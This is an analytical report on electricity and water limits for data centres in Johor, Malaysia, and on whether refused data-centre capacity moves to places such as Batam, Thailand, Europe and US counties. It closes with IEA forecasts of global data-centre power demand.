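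The federal government had approved 12.3 GW of supply by August 2026 but expects maximum demand of 8.39 GW by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). On those numbers, officials expect about a third of the approved capacity to come into use after 2030 or never.

The figure of 23.5 GW for 117 data centres is attributed to a minister on 4 November 2026. It is more than the 22.5 GW that the energy ministry expects the entire country to need in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). It is nearly twice the supply approved in August. It is most likely the total that developers want for their finished campuses, including phases that have no approval and may never have tenants.

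### Why so much reserved power goes unused

Some of the unused power is normal, because a new campus fills up over several years, but some may not be. *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reported that the Energy Commission, which regulates electricity on the peninsula, had found signs of speculative applications. The commission looked at whether developers had committed customers and how much power they used. The government wants data centres to use 85% of the maximum demand they declare, and worries about paying for power stations and lines that nobody needs. Some operators' commitments may also end before the new equipment has paid for itself, according to Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system*.

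If the sites connected in August reached 85%, they would draw about 2.0 GW, 620 MW more than they did that month. Johor and its neighbours could therefore stop approving data centres and still see demand rise by nearly half, as Ireland and Singapore did.

Data centres drew 1,102 MW in April 2026, according to *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (Choy, 2026). Their draw then rose by about 68 MW a month to August. At that rate it would reach 4.9 GW at the end of 2030, which is also what sites would draw if they used 58.5% of 8.39 GW of contracted power. The government's 2030 forecast of 8.39 GW therefore fits the recent trend if it refers to contracted demand. If it refers to actual draw, growth would have to double to 135 MW a month. Hot weather in August probably inflated the recent rate.

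### Does Malaysia have enough power stations?

Malaysian data centres' share of electricity use averaged 7% in 2026 and hit a record 9.3% in the second week of August, according to Siti Safinah Salleh, the Energy Commission's chief executive, in AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026). She blamed hot weather, which makes cooling systems work harder. The same weather had left hydroelectric dams very low, reducing supply as demand rose.

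One of her colleagues said the share could reach 31% by 2035. Bernama's *Electricity Consumption Of Data Centres Expected To Surge To 31 Pct* gives data-centre consumption as 10.5 TWh in 2026 and 73.3 TWh in 2035. Combined with the percentages, those figures imply that total consumption on the peninsula rises from about 151 to 236 TWh, with data centres accounting for 73% of the increase. In Ireland, they accounted for about three quarters of the growth in electricity consumption over the past decade.

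No new gas plants will start up in 2026 or 2027, and the commission plans to get more power from existing plants in the meantime. Economy minister Akmal Nasir says the country needs 9 GW more gas capacity by 2032, partly because it is phasing out coal. Malaysia is tendering for 6–8 GW under its NewGen26 programme. But BMI expects fossil-fuel capacity to grow by a net 3 GW only, from 33.3 GW in 2028 to 36.3 GW in 2031, according to Xinhua. The peninsula also has little access to hydropower from Sarawak, a Malaysian state across the sea on Borneo.

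The usual test is the *reserve margin*, the amount by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. AMRO cites a Tenaga Nasional projection from 2024 that the margin would stay at 28–36% until 2030, within or above the 20–35% that the International Energy Agency recommends. Newer numbers look tighter. AMRO gives the peninsula's capacity as 27 GW, and Bernama reports peak demand of 21.3 GW in 2026, growing by 5.1% a year. If capacity stayed at 27 GW, the margin would be:

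| Year | Peak demand | Reserve margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 21.3 GW | 27% |
| 2027 | 22.4 GW | 21% |
| 2028 | 23.5 GW | 15% |

This is a pessimistic case, since it ignores new solar farms and batteries. Wood Mackenzie expects a second programme, which extends the lives of older gas plants, to keep the margin healthy in the near term. The table agrees with the government's assurance, which covers only two years. *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data* (Zulkifli, 2026) reported on 30 November that supply would be sufficient for that period despite the surge from data centres.

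### Two forecasts for Johor that do not agree

BMI expects Johor's new data centres to need 30 TWh a year by 2031, equal to 18% of the peninsula's electricity supply, up from 6% in 2026. The government's projection is similar, although it covers data centres across the whole peninsula. It rises from 10.5 TWh in 2026 to 73.3 TWh in 2035, which would mean about 31 TWh in 2031 if demand grew at a constant percentage rate.

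Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres will use about 40% of Johor's electricity by 2035, up from about 24% now. This share is larger than BMI's 18%, but it implies much less power. Johor now uses 2.6 GW, of which about 2.0 GW goes to users other than data centres. BMI's 30 TWh a year is an average of 3.4 GW. For that to be 40% of the state's total, other users would have to use 5.1 GW, more than two and a half times as much as now.

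If other demand in Johor grew by 2% a year instead, a 40% share would mean only about 1.6 GW of data centres in 2035. Johor's data centres may already draw 0.7 to 1.1 GW, based on the national draw in August and two estimates of Johor's share. Wood Mackenzie estimates that Johor has 51% of the peninsula's data-centre maximum demand, and AMRO estimates that it had about 80% of Malaysia's operating capacity in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's forecast therefore looks low unless most of the contracted sites stay empty, and BMI's requires Johor to keep adding about half a gigawatt of actual demand every year.

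### Why substations run out first

Johor has about 6.8 GW of generating capacity to meet 2.6 GW of demand, and it can import power from the rest of the peninsula. Johor's lines and substations run at about 30% of capacity on average. Even so, Wood Mackenzie concludes that access to the network has become the main constraint on new data centres, and BMI reaches a similar conclusion.

The state average doesn't show that developers have concentrated in two industrial parks, Sedenak and Nusajaya, where they can't use spare capacity at a substation on the far side of the state. Alvin Tan, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, described the issue as "where power is available rather than whether it is available". The firm found the most immediate shortages at the 132 kV substations that bring bulk power into a district, and at the points where new solar farms could connect to the network.

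If a 132 kV substation is full, a large developer can connect at 275 kV instead and build its own substation on the site. Each 275 kV line carries more power, but the developer needs extra land and equipment, and the lines behind the connection must still have spare capacity. Tenaga Nasional also has a "Green Lane" that shortens connection times for qualifying projects. These options help single sites, but the larger grid projects that BMI describes take five to ten years, so those begun in 2026 will mostly finish after 2030.

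Even large local companies struggle to get enough power. MBSB Research analysts named obtaining extra electricity as one of the main challenges for YTL Power, a Malaysian utility group that wants to expand its data centres to 2.4 GW (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026, *YTL Power berdepan cabaran bekalan elektrik bagi perluasan pusat data*). The shortage also affects tenants. Knight Frank found that only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space was vacant, compared with 4.9% in Singapore and more than 20% in Jakarta and Bangkok.

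Gary Goh of Sprint DC Consulting disagrees. He told reporters in September that the surge in demand was "entirely within grid planning parameters" and would continue to grow predictably. He is probably right about the country as a whole for the next year or two, because Tenaga Nasional signed the supply agreements and knows how much power it has promised. But his argument does not settle the local problem, because a plan can include a substation at Sedenak years before anyone can connect to it.

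Generation inside Johor could become tight in the mid-2030s, when about 2.1 GW of its coal capacity will close, leaving 4.7 GW plus whatever replaces it. The state would need 5.8 GW if data centres drew all 3.8 GW of their maximum demand and everyone else kept using 2.0 GW. Solar farms planned for the east of the state could add up to 4 GW with batteries, but solar panels produce only a fraction of their peak output on average, and none at night.

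The government is already separating data centres from other customers. In November 2026 it announced plans for a wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect supply to homes and factories. An earlier scheme lets companies buy renewable power directly from producers. By June 2025 they had contracted 1.3 GW, all linked to data centres in Johor, according to Wood Mackenzie. AMRO estimates that new tariffs in July 2025 could add 10–14% to a data centre's electricity bill. Malaysia had the lowest average tariff of the five large Southeast Asian economies in 2024, so the increase reduces its price advantage but does not remove it.

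### How much water data centres have asked for and got

Johor's government told the state assembly on 20 November 2026 that the 19 operating data centres had applied for 73.1 million litres a day of treated water and that the state had approved 21.3 million, or 29%. The approved amount is 1.05% of the 2,034 million litres Johor produces each day.

The 21.3 million litres is the amount the state has agreed to supply, as Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) wrongly describes it as use. Actual use is probably lower, because in early 2026 data centres across Malaysia used only about half the water approved for them, according to Choy's June report. If that holds in Johor, the 19 centres use about 10 million litres a day.

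Either amount is small beside the state's other uses. Households take 904 million litres a day and industry 635 million. The remaining 495 million, almost a quarter of production, has no listed user in the state's breakdown and is probably lost mostly to leaks. Data centres' approved supply is less than a twentieth of that 495 million.

However, the approved supply is growing fast. In 2024, 13 data centres in Johor asked for 29.1 million litres a day and got 6.1 million, according to *Water supply to data centres only 21% to 28% of initial requests* (Choy, 2025). The allocation has since more than tripled. Planning permissions point to data-centre demand of 384 million litres a day in Johor by 2030, or 19% of what the state produces now.

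That projection is probably too high. At AMRO's rate of 4.2 million litres a day per 100 MW, the projected volume would supply 9.1 GW of data centres with evaporative cooling, roughly Johor's entire pipeline. The water approved so far for the 19 centres comes to about 1.9 million litres a day per 100 MW, if they have the 1,110 MW that Knight Frank counts. At that rate, 9.1 GW would need about 175 million litres a day.

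Reports about Johor often cite a still larger figure, 808 million litres a day. This is the total requested in the 101 applications that the National Water Services Commission, the federal water regulator, had received by 2024. The commission had approved 45 of them, for 142 million litres a day. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia explains that these figures show requested and approved demand, not consumption or the states' capacity. The applications also came from three states, with 72 from Johor, 27 from Selangor and two from Negeri Sembilan, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Data centres in Johor buying own water, says govt* (2025).

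### How Johor screens projects

Since April 2024 a committee of 20 agencies has reviewed each proposed data centre before the developer may apply for planning permission. The committee checks how much electricity and water the project needs, whether the utilities can supply them, and how efficient the design is. In Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026), chief minister Onn Hafiz Ghazi cited the cut from 73 million litres a day requested to 21 million approved as evidence that the reviews work. The cut may also reflect inflated requests, since applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for more than they need.

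Johor turned down about 30% of the applications it received between June and October 2024, according to AMRO, mostly because developers had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. That refusal rate is high for a place competing for investment, but it covers only five months, before the rules became stricter. The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025) reported that Johor had approved 51 projects by November 2025. A year later only 19 centres were operating. Even if the committee refused every new application, Johor would still have more than 30 approved projects to connect.

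Late in 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that it considered the most water-intensive, needing up to 50 million litres a day. These are the lower tiers of an industry scale that grades how well a site keeps running when equipment fails. W.Media's *How Johor deals with thirsty data centers* describes higher-tier sites as more water-efficient, but they can still use evaporative cooling. The 50-million-litre figure is also odd, because it is more than twice the approved supply of all 19 operating centres combined, so the ban probably stopped few real projects.

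Efficiency limits are a more sensible tool, because they apply to the resource officials want to save. The limit on water usage effectiveness (WUE) for new sites is not demanding. It is 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, which even a site that removes nearly all its heat by evaporating water all year can meet.

Johor has told data centres with evaporative or other water-intensive cooling to wait until 2027 for approval of their water requests, W.Media reports. Developers who do not want to wait can find another source of water or install dry coolers. Dry coolers use extra power in hot weather, which adds to demand on the grid at Sedenak and Nusajaya, where connections are already scarce.

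Water prices will not change many data-centre designs. Data centres pay a special tariff of 5.30 ringgit per cubic metre, plus a contribution towards their pipes, according to Choy's report on water requests. For a 100 MW site that uses 4.2 million litres a day, the tariff is about 8 million ringgit ($2 million) a year, while the site itself costs roughly $3.8 billion to build. The energy ministry says the charges will cover the cost of building and maintaining the supply systems, so their main purpose is to keep households from paying for those systems.

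### New waterworks, wastewater and drought

Johor is easing part of the problem by building more water treatment capacity. In 2024 it announced four treatment plants, costing 1.41 billion ringgit, to meet demand from data centres without disrupting supply to homes, according to Bernama's *Four New Water Treatment Plants In Johor To Meet Data Centre Demands* (2024). An extension at Semangar should add 50 million litres a day, an extension at Layang 160 million, and a third plant at Semangar 200 million. The total of 410 million would cover the 384 million litres a day that data centres are projected to need in 2030, if homes and factories needed none of the new water. Three schemes to store river water for the new plants should be ready by 2030, according to The Star's *Johor expands water treatment capabilities* (2025).

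Data centres could use more reclaimed water. Johor's sewage works produce 1,067 million litres of treated effluent a day, according to The Sun (2025), nearly three times the 2030 projection. In November 2025 data centres were buying 12 million litres a day, about 1% of the effluent, through a partnership between the national sewerage company and a firm called Johor Special Water. Officials now tell operators who need more cooling water to get it from Johor Special Water, Berita Harian reports. ZDATA, a Chinese operator, told Reuters that its Johor site uses only treated wastewater. The main obstacle is the cost of pipes from 13 or more scattered sewage works to the industrial parks, but demand from several parks suggests that operators would pay for them.

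Mohd Ali (2026), in *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar*, reported in November that Johor was also studying whether data centres could run on treated water from polluted rivers, which homes cannot easily use. Newswav's *Johor moves to curb high-water data centres amid environmental concerns* reported a proposal to put future data centres on the coast and supply them with desalinated seawater. Desalination would remove the water limit but needs electricity, which Johor's data centres are also short of.

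Low water levels in dams made water a political issue in November 2026, when opponents claimed that data centres were draining six of them. Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state minister for infrastructure, blamed drought and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that brings dry weather to the region. He said all 19 centres get their treated water from two plants that draw on the Johor River, not from the six dams.

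His answer is convincing about the dams, but the river is exposed to the same drought. He expects El Niño to peak in March 2027. Johor must also supply water to Singapore. Two major disruptions in a single year cut off water to more than a million people in the state, according to Newswav. Data centres use 1% of output, which is too little to cause a shortage on that scale, but they can make one slightly worse on hot days, when their demand peaks.

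### Protests, and who can say no

Malaysia's first protests against a data centre took place in February 2026, over a complex at Johor's southern tip. AsiaOne's July report calls them a turning point in resistance to data-centre construction. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. JLL's Chris Howard thinks people generally like fast data services but object to data centres near their homes because of fears about bills and water "or even just ugly buildings".

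In response to the protests, the Japanese company NTT said its site would use closed-circuit cooling, and Bridge Data Centres said solar power supplied more than half its electricity in Johor. The protests have not stopped approvals, but they could slow construction. JLL found that 57% of projects worldwide were delayed by three months or more in 2025, and it lists residents' objections among the causes, alongside grid connections and equipment shortages.

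No single government can resolve the protesters' complaints, because states control water and planning while the federal government controls electricity on the peninsula. Investment minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament in October 2026 that states sometimes "get excited" about data centres without working out how much water they have (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). He could only warn them. Johor cannot order Tenaga Nasional to build a substation, although the state's committee can refuse a project that has no power.

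The state and federal governments also select for different things. Johor's committee assesses whether a project uses water and power well, and new projects increasingly need renewable electricity. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in February 2026 that the federal government had for one to two years been limiting approvals for non-AI data centres because of their power and water demands, while still prioritising AI projects. This response to scarcity leaves AI a larger share of the available power than an unrestricted market would, but it does less to reduce total demand, since AI campuses are usually the largest.

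### Which limit comes first

Grid connections limit Johor most today. Even a developer with an approved project, a tenant and a dry-cooled design may wait years for capacity at a substation in the right district. Water is the first limit only for developers who want evaporative cooling with tap water, and they can change the design.

By 2030, a shortage of power stations will probably limit Johor's data centres as much as substations do. Approved supply already stands at 12.3 GW, while the government's 9 GW of gas plant is due by 2032 and most major grid upgrades will still be unfinished in 2030. Water should matter less by then if the new treatment plants open on time and more sites switch to wastewater, but a long drought on the Johor River could make water the tighter limit for a season.

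Demand could also fall short before either limit does, since new American restrictions on chips may leave some sites without tenants or hardware. Three measurements would separate these explanations:

- **Growth in power drawn, compared with vacancy.** If growth falls well below 68 MW a month while almost no space is vacant, the grid is holding Johor back. If vacancy rises as well, tenants are the ones missing.
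- **The peninsula's reserve margin.** A margin below 20%, or requests to data centres to cut their draw in hot weeks, would mean that generation had become the limit. Delays in awarding the NewGen26 contracts would be an early warning.
- **Metered water use in the dry months.** The test is whether the 19 centres come close to 21.3 million litres a day around March 2027, and whether the two river plants can still supply everyone when they do.

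## Where does computing capacity go when a place refuses it?

Opponents of data-centre moratoria often argue that a halt saves nothing, because developers build the same halls across the nearest border and use the same electricity there. The usual name for this is *displacement*, the building elsewhere of capacity that one place has refused or delayed. In principle it has a size:

displacement rate = capacity built elsewhere because of the refusal ÷ capacity refused

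A moratorium's effect on total computing capacity depends on what share of the refused capacity is built elsewhere because of it. At 100%, the moratorium only changes where the data centres stand, while at 0% nobody ever builds the refused capacity. The share is hard to estimate because a neighbouring hub might have grown anyway.

### Did Singapore's pause create the boom in Johor?

Johor is the best evidence that displacement happens. *Can't cook or shower* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, dates the construction boom in Malaysia and Indonesia to Singapore's halt on new data centres between 2019 and 2022. James Chai of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told AFP that Johor had 10 MW of data centres about five years ago and has 2,100 MW now. Knight Frank counts only 1,110 MW operating, so Chai's figure probably includes sites that are unfinished or still filling up. By either count,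 capacity has grown more than a hundredfold.

AsiaOne values Johor's gain from Singapore's pause at $35 billion. At Epoch AI's building costs, that would pay for about 0.9 GW of data centres with servers, or 2.9 GW without them. AsiaOne's estimate assumes that Singapore would otherwise have received the money. At its pre-pause pace of about 154 MW a year, Singapore would have approved another 1,075 MW in the seven years to 2026. It approved 280 MW, about 800 MW less.

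Approvals had also been speeding up, by a factor of 2.5 from one five-year period to the next. The second row of the table is based on the assumption that this acceleration would have continued.

| If Singapore had not paused and approvals had | Approvals lost by 2026 | Compared with Johor's operating 1.1 GW | Compared with Johor's operating capacity and pipeline, 9.7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| stayed at the old pace | 0.8 GW | 72% | 8% |
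| kept accelerating | 3.1 GW | 280% | 32% |

The second row is barely possible, because it implies approvals of 3.3 GW in total. At a PUE of 1.3, that capacity would draw about 4.3 GW at full load, while Singapore's entire electricity consumption averaged about 5.5 GW in 2020. Even the first row overstates displacement to Johor, because some of the 800 MW would have gone to Tokyo or Sydney, or not been built. So Singapore's refusal could account for much of what runs in Johor today, but only a small part of what developers plan there.

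The timing supports the same conclusion. The power drawn by Malaysian data centres more than tripled between December 2024 and August 2026, so about 70% of their present load was added more than five years after the pause began. By then demand for AI was growing everywhere, and Malaysia offered cheap land and affordable power.

Chinese companies were another source of demand. Tencent and Alibaba invested in Johor alongside Amazon and Microsoft. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) reports that 32–63% of data-centre capacity across Southeast Asia has links to China. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gives Chinese companies a reason to rent computing abroad. Singapore's later selection criteria would probably have excluded a large hall for one overseas tenant anyway.

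Singapore's pause most likely explains why the cluster formed in Johor. Companies that already served Singapore wanted a site close by, and once the first had built in Johor, contractors, cables and customers were there for the next. AI demand and low costs had more effect on the cluster's size.

### The next places out: Batam and Thailand

Johor has screened projects since 2024, and some developers are already looking further away. Nicholas Tuan, an analyst at the property firm Savills, told Reuters he was seeing more enquiries about Thailand, where companies are building larger campuses. He also called Johor "amongst the most stable" locations in the region, so the move is at an early stage.

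Batam is an Indonesian island a short ferry ride south of Singapore and linked to it by undersea cables. By August 2026 it had attracted at least 16 new data centres at various stages, Fadli (2026) reported in *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies*. One of them, planned by Firmus Technologies, would have a capacity of 360 MW, according to TechRepublic.

The local utility, PLN Batam, can supply 880.5 MW to Batam and neighbouring Bintan. Demand has peaked at 756.5 MW so far in 2026, which leaves 124 MW to spare. Two data-centre applicants have reached the power purchase agreement stage. *PLN Batam Siapkan Tambahan Listrik 2.070 MW* (Alfian L, 2026) lists their requests as 2 × 511 MVA for DayOne, which also owns the large Johor campus, and 2 × 305 MVA for EGS. If "2 ×" means two separate blocks of supply, the requests total 1,632 MVA, more than twice the islands'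 peak demand. If it means a main feed and a backup, they total 816 MVA, which is still more than the peak. PLN Batam plans to add 2,070 MW over the next few years, and most of the proposed data centres cannot run until it does.

Water became a political issue in Batam before most of the data centres had opened. On 5 October 2026, after months of cuts to their tap water, residents blocked the entrance to Nongsa Digital Park, the island's main cluster (The Straits Times, *Batam residents protest against data centre expansion as water shortages worsen*, 2026). The water company blamed drought and an electrical fault. An industry source told AFP that the park draws on a different reservoir from the one that ran low. If so, the data centres did not cause the shortage, but residents still had good reason to ask who would get the water in the next one.

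In late September, the authority that runs Batam's free-trade zone told heavy water users to build their own seawater desalination plants, as Fadli reported in *BP Batam requires data centers to construct desalination plants after water crisis* (2026). Desalination takes roughly 3 to 4 kWh per 1,000 litres, so a 100 MW site that evaporates 4.2 million litres a day would need less than 1 MW to make its own water. The rule therefore adds cost and building time but hardly any load on the grid.

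Thailand has a far larger grid, with a national peak of roughly 37 GW in 2024, and has attracted far more investment. Its Board of Investment approved 42 projects between 2024 and 2026, with 3,400 MW of IT load and 750 billion baht ($22.7 billion) of investment, according to Xinhua's *Thailand tightens data center screening against 4-pillar framework* (2026). Only 35 data centres were operating in September 2026, and only 11 of those had the board's support, although some reports describe the 42 projects as existing data centres. Most of the 3,400 MW is therefore still planned or under construction. TikTok's investment in 2026 alone was $24.6 billion, more than all 42 approvals together, which suggests that the board's total excludes some or all of it.

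On 4 September 2026 Thailand's government ordered a halt to 49 data-centre projects under construction and 117 awaiting permits. According to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026), officials had not acted sooner because developers applied separately to the electricity utility, the water authority and the local building office, so nobody saw the total. Some had registered their data centres as warehouses. It is unclear how binding the order was for sites already under construction. The Business Times' *Thailand puts 49 data centres on hold over resource strain, community impact* (2026) reported a suspension, whereas AFP, in Gulf Times' *Thailand moves to tighten data centre rules* (2026), wrote that the government had "urged" the sites to stop.

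The cabinet approved minimum standards on 10 November, less than ten weeks after the halt. Projects that still need permits must meet the standards before they can operate, while data centres already running get time to adapt, according to Xinhua's *Thailand sets data center rules to balance investment, resource use* (2026). Officials expect to reopen applications in early 2027, with more than 100 prospective operators waiting, according to The Straits Times' *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge* (2026). Large new projects will then compete on what they offer the national economy, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand plans competitive selection for new data centres* (2026). Singapore chooses its projects in a similar way.

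As data centres have spread outward from Singapore, each new location has restricted them sooner. Singapore had about 1 GW of data centres before it stopped approving more. Johor began screening projects about three years after its growth started. Thailand halted nearly five projects for every one it had running, and Batam imposed its water rule before most of its sites were built. A developer who moves to escape one limit can expect to face another within a few years, possibly before the first building opens.

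### Refusals in Europe and Latin America

In 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres for a year, then resumed with limits on power and location. In 2022, the Dutch government also froze permission for sites over 10 hectares with a connection of 70 MW or more, and later restricted them to a few places in the north of the country where Google and Microsoft were already building. The rules therefore moved some of the growth within the Netherlands and led Meta to give up its plan for a site of that size at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam.

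Frankfurt limited new data centres to designated zones in 2022. Developers were already looking at nearby towns such as Hanau, about 20 km away, where the French company Data4 planned a campus of around 180 MW on a former barracks. They stayed close because Frankfurt has one of the world's largest internet exchanges, where networks connect directly to each other. The new sites still depend on much the same regional grid.

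In Denmark the limit is a queue for grid connections, which the state-owned company Energinet manages. The queue delays projects without rejecting them. Developers who cannot wait may try Sweden or Norway, but many apply in several countries at once, so a withdrawal in Denmark does not prove that a project moved.

Uruguay kept a Google data centre project after the company changed its design. The original plan, for a site near Montevideo, would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. It drew protests in 2023, during a drought so severe that the capital's tap water turned salty. Google switched to air cooling and started construction in 2024. When people object only to water use, redesigning the cooling is usually easier than moving the site.

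### American counties and states

The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a developer refused in one can try another. County moratoria also tend to last only months, while officials rewrite their zoning rules. State moratoria would be harder to avoid. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate had counted more than ten new state proposals in a month, including in New York, Michigan, Virginia and Oklahoma.

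Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, has tracked local opposition to data centres since 2023. It found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That was as many as in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reported that the researchers called this a "structural shift" rather than a temporary spike.

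That headline is overstated because its count includes delays as well as cancellations. *Compounding complexity in the data center build phase* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, counts cancellations separately. Developers cancelled 6 American projects in 2024, 25 in 2025, and at least 20 in the first quarter of 2026 after local opposition. Those 20 were worth $42 billion and would have used 3.5 GW. If both counts cover the same disputes, cancellations made up about a quarter of the affected projects and a third of their value.

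The cancelled projects come to $12 billion per gigawatt, which equals Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt minus $26 billion for servers and networking. Developers' announced values therefore seem to leave out the computing equipment. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the $130 billion in blocked or delayed projects would be roughly 11 GW, nearly twice the 6 GW or so that Sightline found had come online in 2025. But many announced projects would never have been built, and a cancellation that follows a protest may have other causes, such as a missing tenant.

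Some of the cancelled capacity probably went to other towns. JLL, which earns fees from developers, writes in *A practical guide to community engagement* that a single facility has doubled some towns' budgets and that these towns now welcome more. However, a project that moves only a few counties away changes little for the grid. If it moves between Virginia counties, it still draws on PJM's regional grid and may wait in the same connection queue.

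Comparable totals for Europe are scarcer. STL Partners' *Public perception and data centre delays* estimates that public concerns have affected nearly $120 billion of investment in Europe and the US together, but this includes everything from delays of a few months to cancellations.

### Which work can move?

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so each 100 km between a user and a data centre adds at least one millisecond (ms) to a signal's round trip. Cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, so real connections usually take 1.3 to 2 times the minimum.

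| Route | Straight-line distance | Minimum round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore to southern Johor or Batam | about 30 km | 0.3 ms |
| Singapore to Bangkok | about 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Singapore to Tokyo | about 5,300 km | 53 ms |
| Singapore to Northern Virginia | about 15,500 km | 155 ms |
| Dublin to Frankfurt | about 1,100 km | 11 ms |
| Dublin to Northern Virginia | about 5,500 km | 55 ms |

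Training can go almost anywhere, because the chips exchange results with each other and not with users. But it needs a large site, and far fewer grids can supply a campus of several hundred megawatts than a 20 MW hall, so a refused training project may still find few places ready for it. Batch work, such as processing a company's documents overnight, is just as mobile and can use smaller sites.

Much AI model serving can move too. A chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, so most users would hardly notice another 50 ms. Delay matters more in spoken conversation, because people usually leave gaps of only about 200 ms between turns, and a round trip from Singapore to Virginia would use up most of that. Distance matters little for agents that work alone for an hour. If such an agent makes 1,000 calls to a distant server and each call adds 200 ms, the task takes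 just over three minutes longer.

Ordinary cloud computing is harder to move. A bank that keeps identical copies of its accounts in two buildings has to update both before it confirms a payment, so the buildings need to be within a millisecond or two of each other. Amazon keeps the separate data centres in each cloud region within 100 km of each other for this reason. Financial exchanges and the hubs where networks meet are harder still to move, because customers pay to be next to them.

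Laws on where data is held can matter more than network delay. A government department that must keep its records in Singapore cannot use a data centre in Batam, however close it is. Dublin's cloud sites serve customers across the European Union, many of whom could accept a site in Spain or Sweden but not in Virginia.

Refusing capacity therefore tends to displace AI work first. Research and development, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, does not need to be near users. A hub that limits data-centre power can push out training and keep the business that depends on location, which is roughly what Singapore set out to do.

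### Delays, and how to measure displacement

Many projects that run into local limits stay where they are and open late. JLL's estimate that 57% of projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025 is good evidence that delay is normal in the industry. It is weak evidence about moratoria, because it does not separate residents' objections from slow grid connections and equipment shortages. It also doesn't measure lost capacity, because it counts projects instead of megawatts and treats a three-month delay the same as a three-year one.

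Counts of refused projects cannot measure displacement either, because they don't record what the tenant did next. If a cloud company loses a site in one county and leases a hall from another developer two states away, the first project looks cancelled and the second looks new. To estimate displacement, researchers would need each refused project's size, intended use and tenant, and that tenant's total capacity by location before and after the refusal. They would then compare any change with the change among similar tenants who were not refused. Cloud companies have most of this information but little reason to publish it.

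Johor has almost no spare colocation space, while more than a fifth of the space in Bangkok and in Jakarta is empty. If capacity moved easily between cities, Johor's overflow should already be filling those empty halls. Some of them may lack the power density or liquid cooling that AI racks need, but even so, space in one city is a poor substitute for space in another.

Thailand plans a public dashboard showing the number and location of every data centre in the country. If it also recorded refused applications, it would help track where refused capacity goes, but it would still cover only Thailand's side of the border.

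### When does a refusal shift capacity, delay it or remove it?

Capacity moves when the computing can be done elsewhere and another place has power ready. Singapore and Johor met both conditions, as did Frankfurt and its neighbouring towns. Most moves happen before construction starts, because a developer with a half-built hall and a signed power contract has too much invested to leave. The 49 Thai sites under construction are therefore more likely to open late than to move.

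A short or conditional halt usually delays projects. Thailand has told applicants roughly when it will reopen, and Ireland now lets developers proceed if they bring their own generation. Waiting a few months is quicker than starting again in a country where permits, a grid study and a land purchase might take two years.

A refused data centre is not built elsewhere if the project depended on that location, if the alternatives are also full, or if the developer never had a tenant. In the last case, no computing capacity is lost, because nobody was going to install chips there.

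For AI, whether the chips get used matters more than whether a particular data centre gets built. A company refused a site in Johor can send its servers to Texas if a data hall with power is free there, and the world's total computing capacity hardly changes. If powered halls are scarcer than chips, the servers sit in storage or the company orders fewer of them, and the refusal reduces the total until someone builds a replacement hall.

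## Is electricity holding back AI compute worldwide?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely used estimates of data centres' electricity demand. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts that demand at 485 TWh in 2025, an average draw of 55 GW. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

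Ireland's 7.66 TWh was 1.6% of the electricity used by data centres worldwide. Johor uses 6 to 10 TWh a year if its sites draw 0.7 to 1.1 GW, and Singapore uses about 5 TWh if its sites use as much per megawatt as they did in 2020. Together the three hubs account for roughly 4%. Even if growth stopped in all three, the world's compute would hardly change. Electricity can therefore hold back AI compute worldwide only if similar limits apply in many more places, above all in the United States.

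### What the IEA expects by 2030

In the first half of 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh in November, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The new figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have adopted or announced. This figure implies growth of about 16% a year, close to the 17% of 2025. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres is growing faster, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that it will triple by 2030.

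These forecasts already include physical limits. Five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Yet the agency kept its outlook to 2030 close to the one it published in 2025, because shortages of energy equipment and chips constrain growth over the next few years.

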